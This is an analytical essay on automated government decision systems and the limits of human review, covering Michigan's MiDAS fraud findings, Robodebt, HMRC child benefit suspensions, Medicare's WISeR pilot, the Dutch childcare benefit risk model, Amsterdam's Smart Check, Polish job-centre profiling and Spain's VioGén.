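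MiDAS compared the wages reported by employers with those reported by claimants and flagged any discrepancy. Some discrepancies came from its own method. According to an earlier opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread a person's quarterly income evenly across every week, even if the claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job, this method would assign her $500 for every week, and her eight truthful reports of zero would look false. Khadija Cole, one of the five claimants, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week for three months.

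Claimants could also cause a mismatch by averaging their own pay. Northern Express describes a woman with a part-time job who was paid every two weeks but had to report her income weekly. She halved each payment, her employer reported her actual weekly earnings, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud.

After flagging a case, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic contact and 14 if they used the post. If a claimant missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency. Certain answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant also stated that she had not meant to give false information. MiDAS had no way to assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake. Unlike the agency's previous questionnaire, the new one did not set out the facts behind the suspicion or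 warn that not replying would lead to a fraud finding.

Many people had stopped claiming benefits by the time the questionnaire arrived, so they had little reason to check for it. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014 and found her guilty of fraud a year later because she had not answered. Government Technology reported that some cases went back to 2007.

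MiDAS usually made its determinations at night. It then issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, along with a demand for the overpaid benefits and a penalty of two to four times that amount. The agency demanded $7,095 in benefits back from Cahoo, plus a $28,380 penalty. Claimants had 30 days to challenge the finding. After that, MiDAS sent a demand for payment with interest, and if they did not pay, it intercepted their state and federal tax refunds. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took money from their wages. The agency collected $5,983.71 this way from Kristen Mendyk, who had moved and said she learned of the findings only when she tried to claim again in 2017.

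### What the agency found when it checked again

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gave the final results for findings that nobody had appealed:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
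| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Taken together, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings it reviewed. It was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Some sources cite a higher figure, 93%, which comes from a partial review in December 2016. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud and that the state had found MiDAS wrong in 93% of the cases checked so far. The Guardian put the number checked at 22,427, all decided by the computer. If those cases are among the 40,195 in the final review, the agency must have reversed about 75% of the remaining roughly 17,800 to reach 85% overall.

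In most reversals, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so they still owed money. In others, it found that the claimant had not earned the reported wages in the weeks concerned. Someone who was overpaid $1,000 by mistake owes $1,000, but a fraud finding with the maximum penalty raises the debt to $5,000.

### Why the gap does not measure human review

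The error rate was 44% with an investigator and 85% without one, but the investigators may not have caused the difference. Cases were not assigned at random, and the agency did not explain in its announcement how it chose which ones to refer. If investigators received the cases with the strongest evidence, fewer of their findings would be wrong even if they contributed nothing. The staff who did the later review may also have been more reluctant to overturn a colleague than a computer.

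The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so any flag an investigator dismissed would be missing from the figures, even if the dismissal was correct. Suppose investigators received 100 flags of the same quality as the computer's findings, 85 of them wrong, and upheld all 15 correct ones. To bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%, they would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 wrong flags, which would be excellent work. But the published figures are equally consistent with investigators who received better cases and dismissed none.

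It is also unclear what "involvement" meant. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017), the agency said that staff had some involvement in roughly 28,000 cases. By August, it put the number referred to an investigator at 22,589, while the number decided by computer had grown from just over 20,000 to 40,195. The August announcement gave no reason for the change, but the agency may have reclassified some cases.

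Court files show that employees sometimes played only a small part in fraud findings. MiDAS moved each case through stages such as "pending adjudication" and "determination issued". An employee's name appeared beside each stage a person had changed, and the word "batch" beside each one the software had changed automatically. In Mendyk's case, an employee opened three fraud issues, and MiDAS then took each from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness still testified that an examiner had made the findings. In another case, an employee entered a claimant's handwritten answers from two years earlier and opened the issues, and the software closed them about four hours later.

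Staff applied the same logic trees as the software in Michelle Davison's case, although her file looks more like human decision-making because employees' names appear beside every stage but one. Under that logic, failing to answer the agency's questionnaire counted as fraud. The agency had sent it to an address that Davison said she had left. The post office returned a later notice as undeliverable, but when Davison updated her address, nobody sent the questionnaire again. She eventually won a late appeal.

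These five cases, which reached court, are not a representative sample, but they show why an examiner's name in a log is weak evidence that the examiner checked the decision. FAST and CSG Government Solutions, the consultancy that managed the project, argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five cases, so automation had not injured those claimants. Judge Lawson rejected this argument because the logic trees dictated the result whether a person or the computer applied them. An examiner who must find fraud whenever someone fails to reply has no discretion over the result.

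CSG had advised the agency to let examiners review the system's recommendations, but its proposal would have required a manager's approval only when an examiner disagreed with the system. Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that people let more errors through when disagreeing takes extra work. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered doing so too punitive. That reluctance may have been one of the agency's better safeguards, given how many fraud findings it later reversed.

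The 44% reversal rate for findings that involved an investigator seems more informative than the gap between the rates with and without one. Investigators may have prevented some wrong findings, but they let through almost 10,000 that the agency could not defend two years later.

### Appeals, the shutdown and the lawsuits

Claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and the state courts. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about one in fourteen, while 62,784 were never appealed. Many people did not learn of the finding until the deadline had passed, and the notices did not mention the right to file a late appeal for good cause. The low number of appeals was a very misleading sign of the findings' accuracy.

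The staff who spoke to claimants could also do little for them. The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collection, according to a later *Cahoo* opinion from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Her staff told callers with questions about the finding itself to hang up and call customer service, because agency policy did not let them transfer calls.

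The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, had MiDAS's automatic decisions switched off in August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often. It had been running for 22 months. An official who headed the policy unit testified that he had earlier advised against the fraud logic trees and that his superiors had ignored him. In September 2015, the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. Michigan later banned findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

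David Blanchard, a lawyer for claimants, told the Metro Times that the agency was still following many of the same abusive standards after it put people back in charge of decisions.

The records showed who had changed a stage and when, but not why, so they were of limited use for questioning these decisions. The "batch" entries let Judge Lawson test the agency's account of who had decided each case, and they presumably helped the agency divide its findings into two groups. Claimants could learn from their notices why the agency thought it had overpaid them, but not why it thought they had lied. *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (FOX 17, April 2016) reported that state auditors wanted the agency to explain its accusations better.

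Several lawsuits followed. In the federal case *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review its fraud findings. The agency announced the agreement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit let a due-process claim for damages proceed because Cahoo and the other claimants alleged that the agency had cut off benefits and seized money without first giving them notice or a hearing. It made no difference to the court that a computer, not a person, had prompted this. By 2023, the evidence showed that none of the four remaining claimants had lost benefits they were still receiving, and that the agency had sent each of them notices and offered several levels of appeal before it took any money. The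 court granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and another supervisor because no earlier case clearly made such procedures unlawful, but it did not decide whether they were unlawful. The availability of appeals counted in the supervisors' favour, although few claimants had used them. Claims against two contractors were still pending at the time of the 2023 opinion, which FindLaw publishes as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*.

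Claimants did better in a state case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, which three people brought on behalf of everyone in their position. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that in most circumstances people can sue the state for money if its officers violate their rights under the Michigan constitution, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. Two months later, and seven years after the agency had switched off the automatic decisions, the legislature set aside $20 million for a settlement, as MIRS News reported in *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022).

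Australia made a similar mistake with Robodebt. The scheme averaged a person's annual income from tax records over fortnights, so people with irregular work appeared to have under-reported their earnings. Staff had previously checked such mismatches before raising a debt, often by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt removed that step and left recipients to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips from years before. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and the next year it promised to refund about 470,000 debts. In both countries, someone who asked for the actual pay dates could have caught the mistake.

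### Child benefit suspensions in the United Kingdom

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also pays child benefit. In 2024 it piloted the use of Home Office travel records to find claimants who might have moved abroad, and in August 2025 it began a much larger rollout. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what changed between the pilot and the rollout.

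In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records and dropped cases where the claimant still seemed to be working in the UK. Those staff were not available in time for the rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after it had suspended payments. Staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

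The travel data were not reliable enough for this use. They recorded people's intention to travel, so a parent who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. They covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. The same happened to people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came back across the land border from Ireland. The Home Office had also searched five years of records instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed this only after the rollout had begun.

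HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments manually. This may be accurate, in which case the data protection rules on solely automated decisions would not apply. But HMRC had removed the main check those staff could have used to spot a false match. That autumn, it trained the new staff to do a simpler and more lenient version of the payroll check, and they cleared 5,327 people, or 22% of the total.

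The latest figures come from a letter by HMRC's chief executive to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases. It had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and found 9,300, or 39%, ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 people investigated were eligible. Some of those found ineligible may have been entitled to the benefit, because HMRC ends payments if a claimant does not reply.

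The pilot had found 54% of cases ineligible, but the difference may not be due to the payroll check alone. After the problems emerged, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of evidence.

HMRC reacted much faster than Michigan. By mid-October it had noticed a rise in phone calls and complaints from members of Parliament, and it stopped opening new cases at the end of that month. It might have missed the problem if it had relied on its count of formal complaints about child benefit, which had not risen. Its records were less useful for measuring the harm, and it could not tell the auditors how long people had waited for their payments to resume or how many had received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

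HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 and restored the payroll check as the first step. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. Of about 650 cases closed by 27 July, almost half were ineligible, according to Marks. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases, so this share could still change considerably. In the first rollout, HMRC closed the eligible cases sooner, and the share found ineligible rose from 8% in December to 41% in February.

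### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, is trying another arrangement. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model began in six states in January 2026. Doctors there need advance approval for more than a dozen services if they want to be sure that Medicare will pay. Private companies assess the requests with AI. They can approve a request without a clinician's review, but a human clinician must review every denial, so the human check applies only to decisions that could deprive a patient of care.

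The companies have a financial reason to deny requests because they receive a share of the money Medicare saves, although they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal (Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Medicare also cuts their pay if they score badly for accuracy and speed, but only by 5% to 10%. Cohen works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records. A clinician who reviews denials for one of these companies therefore works for an employer that earns money when the denial stands.

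Some evidence suggests that the review changes outcomes. In Texas, the companies initially approved about 62% of requests, and 84% after a physician reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures cited in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had failed the first stage, so they were evidently not just signing off refusals. But the figures cover a short period in one state, and they cannot show whether the remaining 16% deserved to be refused.

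Other companies may behave differently. According to the EFF records, two of them denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. A high denial rate does not prove the denials wrong, since Medicare chose services it considered prone to waste. In March, however, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, told Virtix that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the guidance. CMS also complained that some of Virtix's decision letters were blank or incomplete, Hanson reports. A doctor who receives a blank letter cannot tell what evidence would change the decision.

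A patient can also suffer while waiting for a request that is eventually approved. CMS expects an answer within three days, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Sen. Cantwell's office, includes a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. Procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. After a refusal, a doctor can resubmit the request with more detail or, according to the National Law Review, provide the treatment without approval and appeal when Medicare refuses to pay. That appeal does little to help a patient whose doctor will not take the financial risk.

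Nobody outside the programme can yet calculate an overall denial or reversal rate. In June 2026 a group of House Democrats asked CMS for figures on approvals, denials and appeals in each state (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026). They complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data (Becker's, *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Congress could still stop the pilot. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding it, and the temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December.

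## Childcare benefit risk scores in the Netherlands

Dutch officials who checked applications for childcare benefit did not know why software had picked a particular family, whereas Michigan's examiners knew that MiDAS had flagged a claimant because of a discrepancy in reported wages. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, introduced its software in 2013 during a campaign against benefit fraud in which it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents. Some lost their homes, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021 and that about 70,000 children had received compensation.

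The risk score did discriminate, but it probably caused less than half of the harm in the scandal, which people often cite as a warning about algorithms.

### How the model ranked applications

The fullest account of the risk-scoring model is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. About 583,000 households received childcare benefit at the time. The government pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so a mistake in an application can leave a family in debt. The director of the tax authority's benefits division told the regulator that the model was meant to catch errors early and spare families large repayments.

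When a parent applied or reported a change, software calculated a draft award. Once a month it turned the drafts into formal decisions, but the model first selected some for a person to check. Staff had trained the model on past applications known to be correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The total became a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for applications that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones.

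One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points for one answer and −1 for the other, and also gave 8 points if nationality was missing or unknown. The 8 points presumably went to applicants who were not Dutch, since the director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score, though never enough to produce a high score by itself.

The junior finance minister later told parliament, in written answers published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), that officials had added the indicator because of two problems. A criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names, and foreign students had made mistakes when applying for rent benefit. Neither is much evidence of whether a foreign parent living in the Netherlands has filled in a childcare application correctly.

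Nationality has some bearing on entitlement, because a foreign parent must be living in the country lawfully, but no indicator in the model checked for lawful residence. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that a less intrusive method had been possible and that the tax authority had discriminated. Amnesty called it racial profiling. The government replied that the model had not processed data on race or ethnicity. The tax authority removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped to predict errors.

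### What the official saw

Staff said that officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores each month. The tax authority described a slightly different rule, under which officials received all applications scoring above 0.8, topped up with the next highest. An official could check the details against other records, phone the parents, ask them for documents or invite them to a service counter. The official then approved or changed the award.

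The officials could see an applicant's nationality but not which indicators had raised the risk score. The tax authority confirmed to the regulator that the officials did not know why the system had selected a case.

Withholding the reasons for a risk score has some merit, because an official who doesn't know them has to look at the whole file and can't simply look for confirmation. But these officials knew that the software had rated the family high risk, so they had a suspicion they couldn't test. Suppose a nurse takes her children to a nursery beside her hospital, 30 kilometres from home. If the official knew that distance had raised her score, one phone call might settle the matter. Otherwise the official might ask for contracts, invoices and payslips, and still not know whether they had checked whatever had raised the score.

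Without reasons for the scores, officials also found it hard to correct the model. They could not report that an indicator kept flagging innocent people, or object that foreign nationality was raising scores. Staff kept retraining the model on new examples of correct and incorrect applications. If some of those examples came from the officials' reviews, a harsh or prejudiced verdict on one family could have raised the scores of similar families later.

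A selected family could lose money before an official decided on its application. The tax authority told the regulator that selection could delay payment of the new amount, and that it would pay the arrears once an official approved the application. Amnesty describes suspended payments as the immediate effect of selection.

### Harm from the score, the recovery rules and officials' conduct

At 100 applications a month, the model would have sent officials about 9,000 applications between January 2013 and June 2020. Even if every one had come from a different family and ended in a false accusation, that would be about a fifth of the 42,000 parents who came forward. The comparison is rough because the monthly number may have varied and not everyone who came forward had necessarily been wronged. It still suggests that most of the families got into trouble for reasons other than the model, and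 Amnesty International does not claim that the model caused all the harm.

Under the recovery rules, the tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid a family if a childcare contract was missing a signature, or if the parents paid their own share of the costs late or not in full. For a low-income mother with childcare costs of €20,000 a year, for example, the state would cover up to 96%, or €19,200, and she would pay the other €800. If she paid only €700, the tax authority could demand the full €19,200, whereas she would have owed €96 if the benefit had been scaled to the costs actually paid.

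Another rule determined whether parents could repay in instalments. If the tax authority had labelled a parent a fraudster, and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, it automatically added a finding of deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking whether this was true. Parents with this finding could not get a payment plan and had to repay the whole sum at once. Poorer families crossed these thresholds more easily because they received more benefit. Amnesty notes that a single parent working full-time on the minimum wage, with two children in childcare, could receive over €3,000 in one month.

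Officials also caused harm that did not depend on risk scores. A tax authority team looked for organised fraud, often by investigating childcare agencies after a tip from the police or a local health service. Its staff sometimes looked up the scores of the parents involved, but the tax authority said they did not use scores to choose cases. Staff did use nationality to choose cases. After a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it, according to Amnesty. Some officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Managers also had a reason to pursue weak cases, because the fraud operation had to recover enough money to cover its own costs.

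The three causes could also combine. The score made a foreign parent somewhat more likely to attract an official's attention. The official could then find a trivial mistake, treat it as fraud and apply a rule that took back a year's benefit.

### What parents and investigators could not find out

When parents asked what they had done wrong, the tax authority often demanded more evidence of their entitlement but refused to say which information it thought was false or which document was missing. Without the grounds for the decision, parents could not tell which invoice or bank statement might win an appeal. They also had no way of knowing that a risk model existed, so they could hardly contest its scores.

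Better explanations of decisions would not have been enough, because the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld the harsh all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A parent could have known that the decision was based on a missing €100 and still have lost in court. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised the administrative courts along with ministers, parliament and the tax authority. A second inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), warned that the same thing could happen again.

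The District Court of The Hague had already stopped another Dutch system, SyRI, in February 2020. SyRI combined data from several agencies to predict fraud, and the authorities had used it only in "problem neighbourhoods". The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked.

The tax authority's statements about its data were less reliable than its records. In July 2017 it told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. The director withdrew this statement in April 2019, when investigators visited the office and inspected its systems. In January 2020 the benefits database still contained the second nationality of 110,000 Dutch citizens, 3,400 of whom had applied for childcare benefit.

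The regulator obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019 and used them to confirm when the tax authority stopped using the nationality indicator. It could not confirm the tax authority's statement that use began in 2013, because staff had not documented the model's training before March 2016.

In July 2013 the benefits division ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality, to look for unusual activity by particular groups. An employee later deleted the results, citing data protection rules, and only one month's count survived, in a colleague's files. The regulator could not establish whether staff had run the count every month or what they had done with it. When members of parliament asked how far nationality had helped to catch fraud, the minister replied that nobody had recorded this and it was no longer possible to find out.

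These gaps also affected redress. The government offered at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud, without requiring them to prove their exact losses. Amnesty objected that this fixed sum did not compensate anyone for discrimination. To seek such compensation, a parent would have had to show that nationality had affected her case, but even the regulator could not determine how the model had weighed nationality in the years before 2016.

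### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system. Its Smart Check model selected welfare applications that might need investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in June 2025, after the city shared versions of the model with them.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up the contributions of separate factors so that staff can see how much each one raised or lowered a score. It used 15 factors, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a substitute for ethnicity. The model only selected applications, and a human investigator would then examine each one.

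Although the model did not use nationality, in early tests it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The team reduced this gap by changing how much weight different past cases carried in training. When the city tried it on real applications in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch citizens and women. The city had hoped to reduce the number of investigations, but the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

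Amsterdam dropped Smart Check in November 2023. The team could have adjusted the weights again, but the city would have had to justify more experiments on welfare applicants with a model that had shown no clear benefit. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients, had opposed the project early on and objected to scoring applicants at all.

The explanations could not have revealed this bias to an investigator, because an investigator reading one woman's file would see that her assets or addresses had raised her score, and those reasons might seem sound. The bias became visible only when the city compared error rates across groups. Investigators also could not fully undo a wrong flag, since even the applicants they cleared had been investigated.

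Smart Check still compares well with the childcare model. Before putting it into general use, the city tested it for bias, kept the results and had someone with the authority to stop it. The childcare model ran for about five years with an indicator for nationality. The Amsterdam tests had a weakness, because the model learned from data on people whom officials had already chosen to investigate, and those choices may have been biased. Abandoning the model also does not show that caseworkers select people more fairly, and their choices may be harder to test.

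### The 2025 guidance on meaningful human intervention

In October 2024 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that agencies could use automated risk selection without a special law if they examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand, repeated the check periodically and had a person meaningfully assess each selected case. The Dutch government took this to mean that the person selected should face no consequences until after that assessment. How well the conditions protect people therefore depends largely on what counts as a meaningful assessment.

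Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the regulator issued as a draft in March and finalised in July, tries to answer that for the purposes of Article 22 of the GDPR. The draft groups its advice under people, technology, process and governance, and several of its points fit the childcare case closely:

- Reviewers should understand in general how the algorithm reaches its results, which factors matter most and how often it is wrong.
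- They should be able to consider facts the algorithm lacks, correct its data and contact the person concerned.
- The screen should explain a score and avoid cues such as a red warning, because people tend to hold on to the first thing they see.
- Managers should give reviewers enough time and should not punish them for disagreeing.
- The organisation should mix in randomly chosen cases and occasionally plant false outputs.

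The random cases would have addressed a weakness of the childcare system. When every file an official receives comes from the top of a risk ranking, the official knows before opening it that the family is under suspicion. Including files from ordinary applicants means the official has to find out which families have a problem.

The regulator recognises that human reviewers can make matters worse, since they have prejudices too. It also warns that focusing on the review can distract people from whether the decision itself is unethical. The guidance is not a checklist, and it does not cover whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), which announced the final version, leaves open when an outcome counts as a "decision" and when it affects someone significantly. Both questions would matter to a parent whose childcare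 payment was late because of a risk score.

PPC Land reports that some organisations responding to the draft said certain algorithms were practically impossible for reviewers to follow, and asked what legal status the guidance would have. Amnesty International had gone further on the first problem in 2021, proposing that the government stop using opaque systems to detect benefit fraud and prohibit self-learning algorithms in decisions that affect people's rights. Amnesty International (2026) has since published legal and scientific arguments that lawyers, officials and judges can use to contest risk profiling.

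The GDPR makes an organisation responsible for providing meaningful review but sets no standard for the reviewers' competence or conduct. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) proposes that organisations assess both, and that they tell people about the software and the reviewer's role even when a person makes the final decision. Telling people this would have helped Dutch parents, because an agency could follow all of the regulator's advice to reviewers and still leave a parent unaware that a score had singled her out.

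### Would the guidance have changed the outcome?

The guidance would probably have improved the reviews that followed a high score. Officials would have known what had raised the score, and some would surely have questioned why nationality was among the factors. The regulator's condition that human review come before any consequences might also have stopped the tax authority from delaying payments because of a score alone. But if my rough figure of 9,000 applications is right, these improvements would have affected only a minority of the families.

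Human oversight measures would have done little about the recovery rules. Even if an official with plenty of time and a full explanation had established that the mother in the example was €100 short, the rules would still have allowed the tax authority to demand €19,200. The guidance encourages organisations to leave room for individual circumstances, but it cannot change benefits law or how courts interpret it. The guidance would also have missed much of the group profiling, because officials picked out nationalities themselves. Stopping that required enforcing the existing ban on discrimination, which the regulator could not do effectively while the tax authority was giving it wrong answers.

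The tax authority (Belastingdienst) has still not shown that it meets the regulator's conditions. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked it for a plan to make its risk selection meet them. According to the Belastingdienst's response, the regulator was concerned that the tax authority might be unable to show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, that it did not regularly check for discrimination, and that human review after selection was either not always meaningful or not yet proven to be. These concerns are about its selection tools in general, not the old childcare model.

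## Risk scores that officials may overrule in Poland, Spain and Pittsburgh

The Dutch guidance assumes that officials will overrule a wrong score if they have the information, time and freedom to do so. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on other government software. In Poland and Spain, officials nearly always kept the software's result. Around Pittsburgh, child-welfare staff disagreed with their software much more often, especially when it displayed a wrong score. Bail judges in another American city also often disagreed with their software, but most of them made worse decisions by doing so.

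### Job-centre profiles in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by Jędrzej Niklas, describes the groups. Profile I was for people who could probably find a job quickly. About two thirds of people were in profile II and could apply for the widest range of support. Profile III covered around 30%, including people with a chronic illness, a disability or an addiction. In theory they could get some help, but job centres offered them little.

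The software scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as the person's age, sex and education, came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The software then proposed a profile, which the counsellor could accept or change.

Changing a profile took more work than accepting it. The counsellor had to type a justification and saw an on-screen warning that the system recorded every change, so the ministry could check it later. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), reports that nearly a third of job centres changed none in the first six months.

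Counsellors also had very little time. On average, each was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014. That December, the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Overruling a result meant using part of the interview to write a justification, while accepting it only took a click. AlgorithmWatch adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

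Unemployed people had no procedure for appealing a wrong profile, and some did not know they had a profile. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire so that people could not tailor their answers. In its training manual, the ministry told counsellors they could change a result if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and her answers. This presents the override more as a protection against dishonest claimants than against mistakes in the software.

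Counsellors could also influence the result through the answers they ticked. The question about obstacles to finding work offered 22 options, but none for homelessness or a criminal record. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for homeless people whose main problem seemed to be the lack of an address. The override rate does not include choices like this, and the record contains an answer that the person never gave.

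Nobody can say how many profiles were wrong, because there was no independent measure of the right one. Internal ministry documents show that officials adjusted the scoring to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. They later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. A person's profile therefore depended partly on how the ministry wanted to divide its budget.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues were able to examine the algorithm after the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, won access to it in court. They found unreliable data, a misapplied statistical model and a formula that its designers had fitted to assumptions made in advance. Poland's Supreme Audit Office concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, since single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. A counsellor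 could hardly have discovered any of this in a five-minute interview. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament should have specified in law which data it used, and the government decided to abolish the system.

### VioGén and domestic violence in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers ask her a series of questions and enter the answers into VioGén, a system the interior ministry has run since 2007. VioGén gives each answer a weight and estimates the danger of another attack, on a scale from no risk to extreme risk. The risk level determines how much police protection she gets. Officers can change it, but *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) reports that they leave it unchanged 95% of the time.

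Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, took this figure from a 2014 source, so it describes the system's early years. Eticas also restates it as 95% of officers choosing not to alter the score, which is a different claim. In Poland, about half of the counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but together they changed fewer than 1% of profiles.

Eticas offered to audit VioGén internally for free, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas instead worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a survivors' organisation, and drew on public sources and the experiences of women, their lawyers and support groups. It found it unclear whether the officer or the system was responsible for the level of protection a woman received. This may make it safer for an officer to keep the computed level, because if the man attacks again, the officer can point to the software instead of having to defend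 a personal judgement. Workload probably matters too, since Eticas cites research suggesting that busier officers are less willing to question the system.

Some low scores have preceded killings. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes the case of Itziar P., whose risk the police rated as low in 2018. She asked a judge to bar her children's father from visiting them. The judge refused, partly because of the low rating, and seven months later the father killed their two daughters. The rating mainly concerned the danger to the mother, although the judge was deciding about the children's safety.

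According to the Australian broadcaster ABC News, Eticas counted 71 women killed by current or former partners between 2003 and 2021 whose risk score had been medium, low or negligible. The count shows that the system can miss lethal danger, but not how accurate it is. Suppose 100,000 women have low scores and their partners kill one in 10,000, while 1,000 women have extreme scores and their partners kill one in 200. The score distinguishes the groups very well, because the danger is 50 times as high for women with extreme scores, yet ten of the fifteen deaths are among women with low scores.

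High scores are also hard to check because, if the police guard a woman rated at extreme risk and nothing happens, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

Gemma Galdón Clavell, who founded Eticas, told ABC News that VioGén's engineers never had data on what happened to women after the system scored them. That seems too strong, because Eticas' own report mentions studies of how well VioGén predicts new violence, which need such data. A better-founded complaint in the report is that people who helped develop VioGén wrote most of the research on it.

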